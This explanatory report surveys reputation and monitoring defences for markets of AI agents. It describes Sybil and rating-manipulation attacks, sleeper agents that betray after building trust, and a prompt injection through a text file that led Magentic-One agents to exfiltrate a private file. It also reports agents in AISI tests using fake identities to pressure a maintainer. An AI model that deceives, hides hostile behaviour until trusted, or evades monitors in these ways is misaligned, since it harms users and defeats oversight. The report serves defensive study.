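A reputation can wear away even if its holder neither sells it nor plans a betrayal. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved this for a broad class of cases in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004). In their model, customers see only noisy evidence of a seller's conduct and think the seller might be a type that always behaves well. An ordinary seller can profit from imitating that type, but in the long run customers learn which type the seller is and the imitation ends.

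This is because customers who are almost certain that a seller is honest put an occasional bad result down to bad luck, so the seller can cheat occasionally with little damage to its reputation. If the seller keeps cheating, bad results come slightly more often than they would from an honest seller, and a long enough record reveals the difference. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, so a reputation could still last longer than the business. It also assumes that the seller's type never changes. If sellers are sometimes replaced, customers stay uncertain, and a good seller has a continuing reason to prove itself.

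Yang and colleagues built a similar problem into their market. Misled buyers there are less likely to complain about a highly rated seller, and satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. If the platform lowered every rating in proportion to complaints, it would punish honest sellers for the mistaken ones and go easy on trusted sellers who lie. They propose this penalty instead:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

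Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the severity of the penalty. The platform does not penalize complaint rates up to τ, which it estimates from the sellers with the fewest complaints. The term with λ makes the penalty grow with the rating. In the simulation, τ was about 7.5% and λ was about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect rating lost about 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same excess of complaints.

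This rule gave consumers and honest sellers the best combined result of the policies Yang and colleagues simulated. But the platform can't work out λ from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues set λ by assuming how quickly scrutiny falls as ratings rise, and leave estimating it from audits to future work. The method also needs some buyers to discover the lie eventually, but for a leaked contract D might stay at zero.

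### Credibility scoring

Researchers have also tested reputation in teams of agents that all answer the same question. This is an easier setting than a market because the system can compare the answers, but it still needs a way to decide which were wrong.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave this job to a stronger model. Their main experiments used teams of five small language models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Each agent began with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After each question, GPT-4o mini graded the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. The system then updated each agent's score:

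new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

The constant η sets the speed of learning. A coordinating model saw the scores when it combined the agents' answers to the next question.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen models from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains for every benchmark and model, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for one combination of the two. The scores also helped when most agents were hostile. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy stayed at around 31% with one to four saboteurs among the five agents, while the same coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%.

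A simple majority vote nevertheless did better on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge distorted the scores by wrongly dividing the credit for long chains of reasoning. Some saboteurs also switched to the right answer after reading other agents' messages, which a capable attacker would avoid doing.

The results depended heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini often approved faulty programs, even though it had a reference solution and tests. On 50 programming problems, teams with credibility scores solved 16% or 12%, depending on how the agents were connected, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that an operator with a good enough judge might do better to give the judge the task directly.

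All the saboteurs were hostile from the first question, so the experiment shows that a score can identify consistently bad agents. It didn't test agents that behave well at first and turn hostile later.

### Dynamic Reputation Filtering

Agents can rate each other instead of relying on a separate judge. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic Reputation Filtering, a system that chooses agents for a team partly by their reputation. All the agents ran on the language model DeepSeek-R1, but 30% were prompted to perform at high ability, 30% at low ability and the rest in between. The agents marked each other's answers, and marks from agents with better reputations counted for more.

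This weighting gives reputable raters only a modest advantage. The weight of an agent's marks is proportional to e raised to the power of its reputation, which lies between 0 and 1. A rater with a perfect reputation therefore counts only 2.7 times as much as one with the worst possible reputation, and three of the latter can outweigh it.

DRF did somewhat better than DyLAN, an earlier system that also selects agents by mutual evaluation. With three agents chosen from a pool of 18, DRF solved 92.9% of programming problems, compared with 88.3% for DyLAN. With five agents chosen from 18, DRF solved 70.5% of logic puzzles, compared with 66.2% for DyLAN.

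These figures provide little evidence about hostile agents. Lou and colleagues treat a malicious agent as one that gives random or wrong answers, much like an incompetent one. The marking prompt tells every agent to be strict and doesn't mention the agent's ability level, so the bad agents apparently still marked others honestly.

Agents whose reputation exceeds 0.9 are exempt from further reputation checks, so an attacker could behave well until it passes that threshold and then misbehave without facing those checks. An agent starts at 0.5, and each good answer moves its reputation part of the way to 1. With the default settings and answers marked 0.9 out of 1, it would pass the threshold after 18 rounds.

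The published penalty formula also contains an error. Lou and colleagues explain that a lower mark should cause a bigger fall in reputation, but the formula multiplies the fall by the mark. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 would lose 0.04 for a mark of 0.5 and nothing for a mark of zero. The program itself may be correct, since bad agents did lose reputation in the tests, but anyone who built DRF from the paper would get a system that doesn't penalize the worst answers.

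### MiniRep

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested betrayal directly. Its system weighs the answers of ten agents, three of them malicious, and uses seven of those answers for each task. In two of the seven types of attack, the malicious agents behaved well for the first 30 of 100 tasks and then began giving wrong answers.

MiniRep weights each answer using both the agent's record and checks on the answer itself. Before combining the answers, it measures how well each one agrees with the others, counting agents that run on the same model as one source. A small language model trained for the purpose also estimates whether each answer is correct. MiniRep can then reduce the weight of a suspicious answer even if the agent has an excellent record. After each task, it uses the same evidence to update the agents' records, in which the measure of recent quality falls faster than it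 rises. MiniRep does not have access to the official solutions at any point.

The comparison included seven other methods, among them a majority vote and the beta score. All the methods that keep a record received the same estimates of quality after each task, but only MiniRep used them beforehand. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average results were:

| Method | Accuracy without attacks | Accuracy under attack | Loss in percentage points |
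|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25% | 43.75% | 15.50 |
| Beta score | 55.25% | 54.37% | 0.88 |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 4.80 |

MiniRep was the most accurate under attack, but the beta score lost less accuracy. In the same experiment, a malicious answer was among the seven chosen in 31% of attacked tasks under the beta score and 51% under MiniRep. When one was chosen, it matched the final result 41% of the time under the beta score and 26% under MiniRep. Multiplying these averages gives attackers a rough success rate of 13% against either method, so MiniRep's lead on MATH seems to come mostly from choosing better among the honest answers.

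MiniRep resisted attacks better on programming tasks, where attacks lowered results by an average of 2.88 points with the beta score and by zero with MiniRep. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also report eight tests on these tasks in which agents first built a reputation and then attacked. MiniRep beat the best of the other seven methods in five tests, tied in two and lost in one. The winning margins were only 1 to 3 points, or one to three tasks out of 100, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't claim that they are statistically significant.

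Some of the test conditions favoured MiniRep. Its training data included both kinds of delayed attack, although on different tasks. It also flags at most 30% of the agents as suspicious on any one task, which was exactly the share of malicious agents in the experiment. An operator on an open network wouldn't know that share, and a fourth attacker could go unflagged because of the limit.

The firm could apply the basic idea by hiring several translation agents for each contract and comparing their work. Three would cost $120, still well below the $300 for a human translator. This would help the firm detect a missing clause, but it would also give three agents a copy of the contract that they could leak.

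## False identities, fresh starts and bought ratings

If the firm hires three translation agents to compare their work, and Quickword's operator secretly runs all three, the firm pays for three agents but gets work from only one operator. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by controlling many identities that pass for independent parties. It works on votes, ratings and comparisons because they treat each identity as a separate party.

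An operator can also drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Both attacks are easy because anyone can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second.

### Why different keys don't prove different parties

Many networks guard against faulty members by giving the same job to several of them, but this protection fails if one attacker holds most of the identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a network without a central authority could prevent such attacks.

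A relying party sees only messages, so it can't tell directly whether messages signed with two keys come from two companies or from one program. One thing it can test remotely is computing resources, because two computers can do more at once than one. It could send every identity a puzzle at the same time, each taking an ordinary computer a full second to solve, and require all the answers within that second. An operator with one ordinary computer could then answer for only one identity.

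If identities are checked by testing their computing power, an operator with the power of a thousand ordinary machines can still pass for a thousand parties. The relying party also has to test every identity at the same time, since a single machine could otherwise answer for many in turn. Accepting newcomers on the word of existing members doesn't help much either. If five members have to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

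Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Equal resources are especially unlikely among AI agents, because some run on laptops while an attacker can rent a data centre's machines by the hour.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but the authority must give each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for that. About half of the surveyed papers either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it. For agents, the authority would have to establish that each operator is a distinct person or organisation.

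### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

By cheating, Quickword's operator stood to lose the $38 it expected to earn from all its future jobs, assuming it couldn't come back under a new identity. If customers treat new agents the same as old ones, the operator can leak a contract, register a new agent the same day and lose nothing. Under the beta score, a new agent starts at 0.5, so an operator whose agent falls below that does better by registering a new one.

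Customers can discourage this by treating newcomers worse. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record. Suppose customers expect a new translation agent to do its first ten jobs at cost, so its operator makes no profit on them. After a fresh start, the operator's expected profit is

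2 × 0.95¹¹ + 2 × 0.95¹² + … = 38 × 0.95¹⁰ = $22.75

Whitewashing now costs the operator $38 − $22.75 = $15.25, which is enough to deter it from stealing anything worth less than that.

Every honest newcomer loses the same $15.25 as a cheat who returns under a new name, because customers can't tell them apart. A longer period of dues would deter bigger thefts, but it would also drive away more honest operators.

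Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by deviating) in their model sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues. The model assumes a large number of players who meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes.

They also considered charging an entry fee. Customers could then trust newcomers immediately, but a fee of $15.25 would keep out an operator who expects to translate only a few documents. Another option is for an authority to give each party one free pseudonym that the party can never replace, using encryption so that even the authority doesn't know who holds which pseudonym. This protects privacy and makes whitewashing impossible, but the authority must be able to tell the parties apart.

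### Copying the whole rating graph

False identities can also create a good record from nothing. A reputation function computes a score for each agent from all the ratings that agents have given each other. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the raters are, as with an average rating. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks, except useless ones that give everyone the same score.

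The ratings form a graph with a point for each agent and an arrow for each rating. Suppose the function ranks agent H above agent L.

1. L's operator creates a new identity for every agent in the graph, including H and L.
2. The new identities rate each other exactly as the originals do. If A gave B four stars, the copy of A gives the copy of B four stars.
3. The graph now consists of two identical halves. Swapping them leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric function must give each copy the same score as its original.
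4. The copy of H therefore ties with H, and L's operator controls the copy.

L's operator has matched H's reputation without doing any jobs or getting a rating from anyone honest. The proof applies to every symmetric formula, so switching to a different symmetric formula won't help. It assumes that the attacker knows the pattern of ratings and can create identities and ratings freely, but both assumptions are nearly true on a public registry.

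A relying party can avoid this attack by counting only chains of ratings that start from itself, which makes the scoring asymmetric. No arrow leads from the original half of the graph to the copied half, so the copies score nothing. One such method, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an agent by the largest amount that could flow to it from the relying party. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions resist Sybil attacks, in the sense that no false identity gets a better score or rank than the attacker could get without it.

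### Adding up the scores of all the false identities

This standard considers each identity separately, but an attacker can use all of its identities. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore added the scores of an attacker's identities together. They studied systems such as file-sharing networks, where members do work for each other and a member's score determines how much help it gets.

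Suppose Quickword's operator has done honest work that earned Quickword a link of capacity 10 from the firm. The operator then creates 100 false agents, each of which claims to have done work worth 10 for Quickword. Under maximum flow, each false agent scores 10, because everything that flows to it must pass through the firm's single link. None of them scores higher than Quickword, so the attack fails by Cheng and Friedman's standard. But the 101 scores add up to 1,010, of which the operator earned only 10.

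Stannat and colleagues measure the cost of an attack by the score that the attacker's real work would earn if all its identities were merged into one. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if the total score can grow without limit in proportion to this cost. They proved that such an attack exists against any reputation function with the following properties:

- A chain of work leading to an agent always earns it some score.
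- Agents with no links don't affect anyone else's score.
- For a given relying party, scores don't depend on the other agents' names.
- Adding another false agent alongside the existing ones doesn't lower their scores.

The proof assumes that the false agents' scores are high enough to get them work. It repairs a 2011 result by Sven Seuken and David Parkes, who had treated the attack as requiring no work because they didn't count the honest work the attacker had done earlier.

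To prevent the attack, a scoring function must ensure that the combined score of all the agents behind one link never exceeds what one of them would get alone. Stannat and colleagues proved that this rule, along with several others, keeps the false agents' total score within a fixed multiple of the attack's cost. But the limit also applies to honest agents behind the same link, so some get lower scores than they deserve.

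Capping reputation scores may not limit the harm. Personalised PageRank, a version of Google's method for ranking web pages that starts from a chosen page, never gives a score above 1, but Stannat and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker can use it to obtain unlimited work. A high rank can be enough, because a relying party that always picks the top-ranked agent may pick the attacker any number of times.

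### An open registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent or rate one without permission. The first registries opened in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains as of 13 May 2026. Most of the agents seem to be placeholders, since only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

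A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operator, but it checks only the address of the account, or wallet, that sends the rating. An owner can therefore open another wallet and use it to rate their own agent.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet to be reliable, and found that an average of the registry's ratings meets none of them.

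**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Some raters gave marks out of 5, others gave marks out of 100, and others used the number to report an agent's revenue in dollars. Even Ethereum ratings that shared the label "review" apparently mixed marks out of 5 with marks out of 100. The standard deliberately allows this variety so that developers can record whatever they find useful.

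**A few hostile ratings must not be able to change the score by an arbitrary amount.** The registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

**Each rating must come from a real transaction.** Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents typically use. Some of the others may have paid in another way, but the registry contains no evidence of it.

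**Manipulating a reputation score must cost more than it brings in.** Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

At these prices, even Cheng and Friedman's attack is affordable. Copying all 122,798 ratings on Base at the median fee would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

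According to Xiong and colleagues, the standard's specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and the registry's averaging function works only if the caller supplies a list of raters to include. The specification leaves other services to decide which raters belong on that list, so it would be unfair to fault the registry for not providing a vetted score. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating the raters don't exist yet, so a purchasing agent that consults the registry today has no good way to choose its list.

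### The price of a better average

A registry could easily block the rating of −155,000 by accepting only numbers from 0 to 100. An attacker would then need more ratings, but not many. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its operator wants to raise the average to τ by adding ratings of 100. The number needed is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent whose four ratings average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median fee on Base, those two ratings cost $0.0054 in total. Xiong and colleagues found that, among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra rating to reach 90.

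They recommend using the median, or an average that ignores extreme values. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as everyone else combined. That would be hard if identities were scarce, but on Base it costs about $4.20 to post 1,553 false ratings, enough to outnumber the honest ratings of even the most-rated agent.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the price of a rating. The comparison is rough because an agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The small sums suggest that few people were making real purchases based on these scores.

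### Who paid for the reviewers' wallets?

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were false by tracing the money in their wallets. A new wallet normally can't send a rating until someone gives it currency for the fee. For each reviewer, they identified the wallet that first funded the reviewer's wallet, then the one that first funded that wallet, and so on. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same source, they flagged all of those reviewers as likely members of a coordinated group.

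| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no valid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The last column gives the share of rated agents that would have no ratings left if the registry deleted those from flagged reviewers.

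The test can flag innocent people. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often receive their first funds from the same exchange wallet, so strangers can share a funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges. Users could also look like one group if a company gave them all their first few cents.

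The test can also miss attackers, because an operator can fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. When Xiong and colleagues looked at contracts separately, they found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. Seventy-nine of the wallets were never used again.

The percentages could therefore be too high or too low, but the reviewers' behaviour suggests that much of the activity was coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70.

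However, coordinated ratings aren't necessarily fraudulent. Among agents that also had other ratings, ratings from flagged reviewers raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if operators were promoting their own agents. But they lowered it by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Many of the agents rated on Base didn't have a description file, so nobody could have learned from the registry how to hire them. Some of these ratings may come from automated tests, or from people trying to make a service look busy. Whether or not the ratings are fraudulent, a relying party can't learn from them how customers were treated.

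### Starting from raters you already trust

A relying party that knows a few honest raters can build on their judgement. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks that Sepandar Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003, does this with a set of pre-trusted agents.

An agent's score is the share of time that a hypothetical visitor would spend at that agent. The visitor starts at a pre-trusted agent. At each step, it jumps back to a pre-trusted agent with fixed probability a, and otherwise moves to an agent that the current one rates well.

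The visitor can reach a group of false agents only through an honest agent that rates one of them well. Let x be the probability, at any given step, that the visitor is at an honest agent and would go to a false one next unless it jumps back. If the false agents rate only each other, the visitor stays among them until its next jump. Their combined score s satisfies

s = (1 − a)(x + s), so s = (1 − a)x / a

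With a = 0.2 and x = 1%, the group's combined score is 4%, four times what came in from honest agents, so rating each other does help the false agents. But the formula doesn't include the number of false agents, so ten thousand of them get the same combined score as ten.

Stannat and colleagues don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed, because somebody has to choose the pre-trusted agents. Whoever makes that choice has a lot of power over the market, and attackers know whom to bribe or hack. An honest newcomer also scores zero until an agent connected to the pre-trusted ones rates it well.

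### Requiring a payment or a deposit

A registry could instead accept ratings only from paying customers. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with this proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the rated agent received the money before the reviewer posted the rating.

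This check is currently difficult. Of the 669 ratings on Base whose proofs could be matched to a particular payment, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow account, which holds the money until a job is finished. These payments don't show which agent the money was for. The escrow system would have to record that, but the public record would then show who hired whom, which a firm with confidential contracts may not want.

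Even a genuine payment doesn't prove that the customer is independent of the seller. Quickword's operator can open a second wallet, pay itself $40 and leave a perfect rating. The operator gets the $40 back, so the false rating costs only the fees. If the platform kept 5% of each payment, the rating would cost $2, or about 740 times the median fee on Base, but honest sellers would also lose 5% of every sale.

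Honest users can get a deposit back, so it costs them much less than an entry fee of the same size. Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters could put down a deposit that they lose if somebody successfully disputes the rating. Sellers could also put down a deposit when they register and lose it if they cheat, which would discourage whitewashing.

However, a deposit does little to prevent leaks, because customers can rarely trace them to a particular agent. Somebody also has to judge the disputes, and attackers can file false ones against honest raters.

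Requiring deposits from raters can make manipulation easier. Most customers gain nothing from leaving a rating, so many will stop if it ties up their money. In the earlier example, an attacker needed two false ratings to outweigh four honest ones. If only two honest customers leave ratings, with the same average of 85, one false rating is enough. A deposit makes manipulation more expensive only if it raises the price of each false rating by a larger factor than it reduces the number needed.

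### Trust as a limited budget

A market can limit how much false agents can take in total, instead of trying to identify them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that does this. Each agent has links to agents it trusts, and the capacity of a link is the amount of money it will support. A payment goes through only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough free capacity.

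Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10. The attacker can create any number of identities and give them links to each other with a capacity of 1,000. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group still has to cross one of the two original links, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 in total at risk at once.

This works because AgentValve reserves capacity. When a buyer pays 10 through a link with a capacity of 10, nobody else can use the link until the buyer reports on the job. Under plain maximum flow, by contrast, each of the 100 false agents in the earlier example could count the same link again.

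The buyer's report then decides what happens to the reserved capacity:

- If the buyer is satisfied, AgentValve frees the capacity and also gives the buyer a direct link to the seller, or enlarges an existing one, by the amount of the payment.
- If the buyer reports bad service, the capacity disappears permanently.
- If the buyer gives a neutral report, or none before the deadline, AgentValve frees the capacity and creates no new link.

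In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Two simpler policies, which based spending limits on the number or value of good ratings, allowed 10,000 times as much. This difference was bound to appear because the simpler policies had no overall cap, so the test mainly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly.

The limit also blocks honest payments. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments, each worth about $12 or less. Even with the most generous limits on the length and number of routes, AgentValve allowed only 50 of them. For 44 of the payments, the network didn't have enough capacity on any combination of routes. In simulated networks with many more links, nearly all payments went through if AgentValve could split each one over at least two sufficiently long routes. The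 system would therefore be most restrictive in a new market, where agents have few links. Approving a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is small for a $40 translation but more than some agents charge for their services.

### What AgentValve assumes

AgentValve's first links still come from a set of agents that Zhang, Luo and Kate assume to be honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. A new seller can get a link from one of these agents by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so an attacker who wants a capacity of 20 must first pay 20. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, which makes it another form of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

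The cap limits only the amount at risk at any one time, so total losses can exceed it. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, AgentValve frees the capacity and the attacker can steal the same amount again. With the two links of 10, five undetected rounds would cost honest buyers 100. Extending the deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

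The cap can also grow. An attacker that does an honest job for 100 and gets a good report gains up to 100 of new capacity, which it can use for a later fraud. AgentValve therefore doesn't prevent an agent from behaving well until a valuable opportunity arrives and then cheating, but it limits the size of the fraud to what earlier buyers were willing to pay.

Malicious buyers can hire honest sellers and falsely report bad service to destroy capacity along the route. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what the attacker has paid honest agents. The limit is five times that amount if routes can have at most six links. A malicious buyer can also repeatedly reserve capacity and let the deadline pass. Zhang, Luo and Kate leave a full solution to this for future work.

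The most important limitation for the purchasing firm is that AgentValve protects only the payment. The firm risks $40 on the translation but $50,000 on the confidentiality of the contract. If the translation is good and the firm doesn't notice that the contract has leaked, the firm will report that it is satisfied, and Quickword will gain capacity for its next customer.

### Paid praise and invented crowds

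A seller can also pay real customers for good ratings. These customers are distinct people with their own wallets, and they may have bought something, so a certificate of identity, the shared-funder test and a proof of payment would all fail to catch them. AgentValve handles this case better because its cap treats a bribed agent as part of the attacker's group and counts the links that lead to it. But an attacker would do best to bribe an agent that many others trust, which would make the cap much higher than 20.

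Buying a whole identity may be simpler than buying ratings. Each agent in an ERC-8004 registry is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token. The transfer is public, and the registry clears the agent's payment address when it happens, but anyone who checks only the average rating won't notice that the agent has a new owner.

False identities can also influence people who don't use scores, as probably happened to the maintainer of XZ Utils. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in its tests had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. An operator may therefore be able to simulate a crowd of people without hiring a team, and the agents may do it without being told to deceive anyone in particular.

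Most of the defences above would not help a maintainer in this position. People who comment on a free software project don't usually pay anyone, and few would put down a deposit to report a bug. The maintainer can still ignore the number of requests when deciding whether to accept a change, and check the code itself.

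## Behavioural analysis of agents at work

A software maintainer who reads a proposed change, whoever sent it, judges conduct directly. Behavioural analysis extends this to everything an agent does while it works, and can reveal problems that credentials and ratings don't. A thief with the purchasing agent's key may request files that agent has never needed, and the well-rated Quickword may start making unusual requests after being hijacked through a hidden instruction.

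Behavioural analysis detects misuse only when it looks different from normal work. If a thief steals the key of an agent hired to translate contract 17 and uses it to request that contract from the file server, the request looks the same as one from the agent.

### Actions, habits and messages

The simplest check compares a single action with the agent's task. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant that may look at its user's calendar to tell people whether he is free. A stranger wrote to ask what he was doing, and the assistant replied that he was having dinner with his wife. It had permission to read the calendar and send email, but its task didn't require it to tell strangers about his evening. A monitor given a description of the task can flag the reply. The check works better when the description is precise, because almost any action fits an instruction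 like "deal with my email".

A monitor can also compare an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent opens an average of four contracts an hour. If it opens them independently and at random times, the chance that it opens 12 or more in a given hour is about 1 in 1,100, so such an hour is worth investigating. This comparison requires no knowledge of the task, but it can't distinguish a hijacked agent from one that is opening more contracts because its firm is preparing for an audit.

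Some attacks are visible only in the messages among several agents. A monitor designed by He and colleagues represents a group of agents as a graph, in which each agent or tool is a point and each message or tool call is an arrow. The monitor checks whether each agent keeps to its role and whether each message contains injected instructions. It also compares chains of arrows with a library of possible attack routes. A language model drafts this library from the system's design, and security staff correct it. When a chain matches, the monitor repeats its checks along that chain with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

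Researchers tested a behavioural monitor on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a coordinating agent directs several specialists. The user asked for help with a text file, which contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program. One agent opened the file, the coordinator passed on the request, and another agent ran the code, which uploaded a private file to an outside server. Opening files, passing on requests and running code were these agents' ordinary jobs. The monitor traced the attack through the whole chain.

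He and colleagues also report that their monitor caught both attacks they staged on the email assistant. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it would, because the paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't compare the monitor with any other.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a large company's agents carry out a million actions a day, and ten of these are hostile. A detector flags 99% of hostile actions and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

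10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real alarms
999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 100 people working eight hours a day. If the detector blocks every action it flags, it stops 10,000 legitimate actions a day.

Catching more of the attacks would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all of them would add only one real alarm every ten days. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

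A second detector could check the actions that the first one flags. With the same error rates, this would leave about 100 false alarms a day and nearly all of the real alarms, if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. The mistakes of two language models that read the same text are often correlated.

The company could also count alarms per agent. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 agents that carry out 100 each, and one hijacked agent carries out all ten hostile actions. An honest agent sets off about one alarm a day, while the hijacked agent sets off about eleven. If staff investigate only agents with at least eight alarms in a day, they will almost always find the hijacked agent, and they will investigate one of the honest agents about once every twelve days.

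However, the hijacked agent may have done most of its damage before it sets off its eighth alarm. If the attacker spreads the ten actions over ten agents, none of them stands out. The calculation also treats false alarms as independent, but an honest agent with an unusual job may set off the same alarm repeatedly.

### Letting suspicion build up

*DynaTrust* combines checks on single messages with a running record for each agent. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. The rest go to a jury of agents that have suitable expertise and high trust scores. Each juror votes on whether to block the instruction and states its confidence. The jury's verdict depends on

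risk = Σ(vote × trust × confidence) / Σ(trust × confidence)

where a vote is 1 to block and 0 to pass. The system then updates the sender's trust score, with unsafe instructions counting far more than safe ones. When the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts off the agent and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory. An empty memory removes a hidden instruction that the old agent had saved. It wouldn't help if the hostile behaviour came from the model's weights, because a replacement running on the same model would inherit it.

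*DynaTrust* tested its system on programming teams that included sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears. Across four agent frameworks and five models, the system blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier system that judges each exchange separately. Isolating an agent after its first failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust. With isolation, the agents completed 66.5% of harmless tasks correctly, compared with 84.9% with DynaTrust and 85.4% without any defence.

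Waiting for evidence to build up therefore avoids many mistakes, but it lets a hostile agent stay active for longer. In a demonstration with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the sleeper agent's trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34, but the system didn't isolate it until turn 69. The jury could block individual instructions in the meantime, but the delay is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a single clearly malicious action can make trust collapse.

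The low false-alarm rate is also less useful when attacks are rare. In the test, one task in six was an attack, and about 89% of the alarms were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, DynaTrust would raise about 22,000 false alarms and nine real ones across the company's million daily actions.

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected agent in a multi-round debate its own detector, rather than relying on a central monitor that an attacker could take over. The detector is a small language model trained on over 100,000 pairs of responses to score constructive contributions above misleading ones. After each round, it ranks the other agents and blacklists the lowest few. The protected agent ignores them for the rest of the debate, although other agents can still read their messages.

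Feng and Pan tested the SentinelNet detector on teams of eight agents, three of them malicious, under six kinds of attack. It classified between 85.9% and 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the set of questions. Two earlier defences were less accurate, with G-SafeGuard classifying 68% to 73% correctly and AgentSafe 74% to 79%. SentinelNet wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones, so the abstract's claim of detection "close to 100%" is overstated. Under the three strongest attacks, the teams answered 83% to 88% of questions correctly by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% when there was no attack. SentinelNet added about 5% to the running time.

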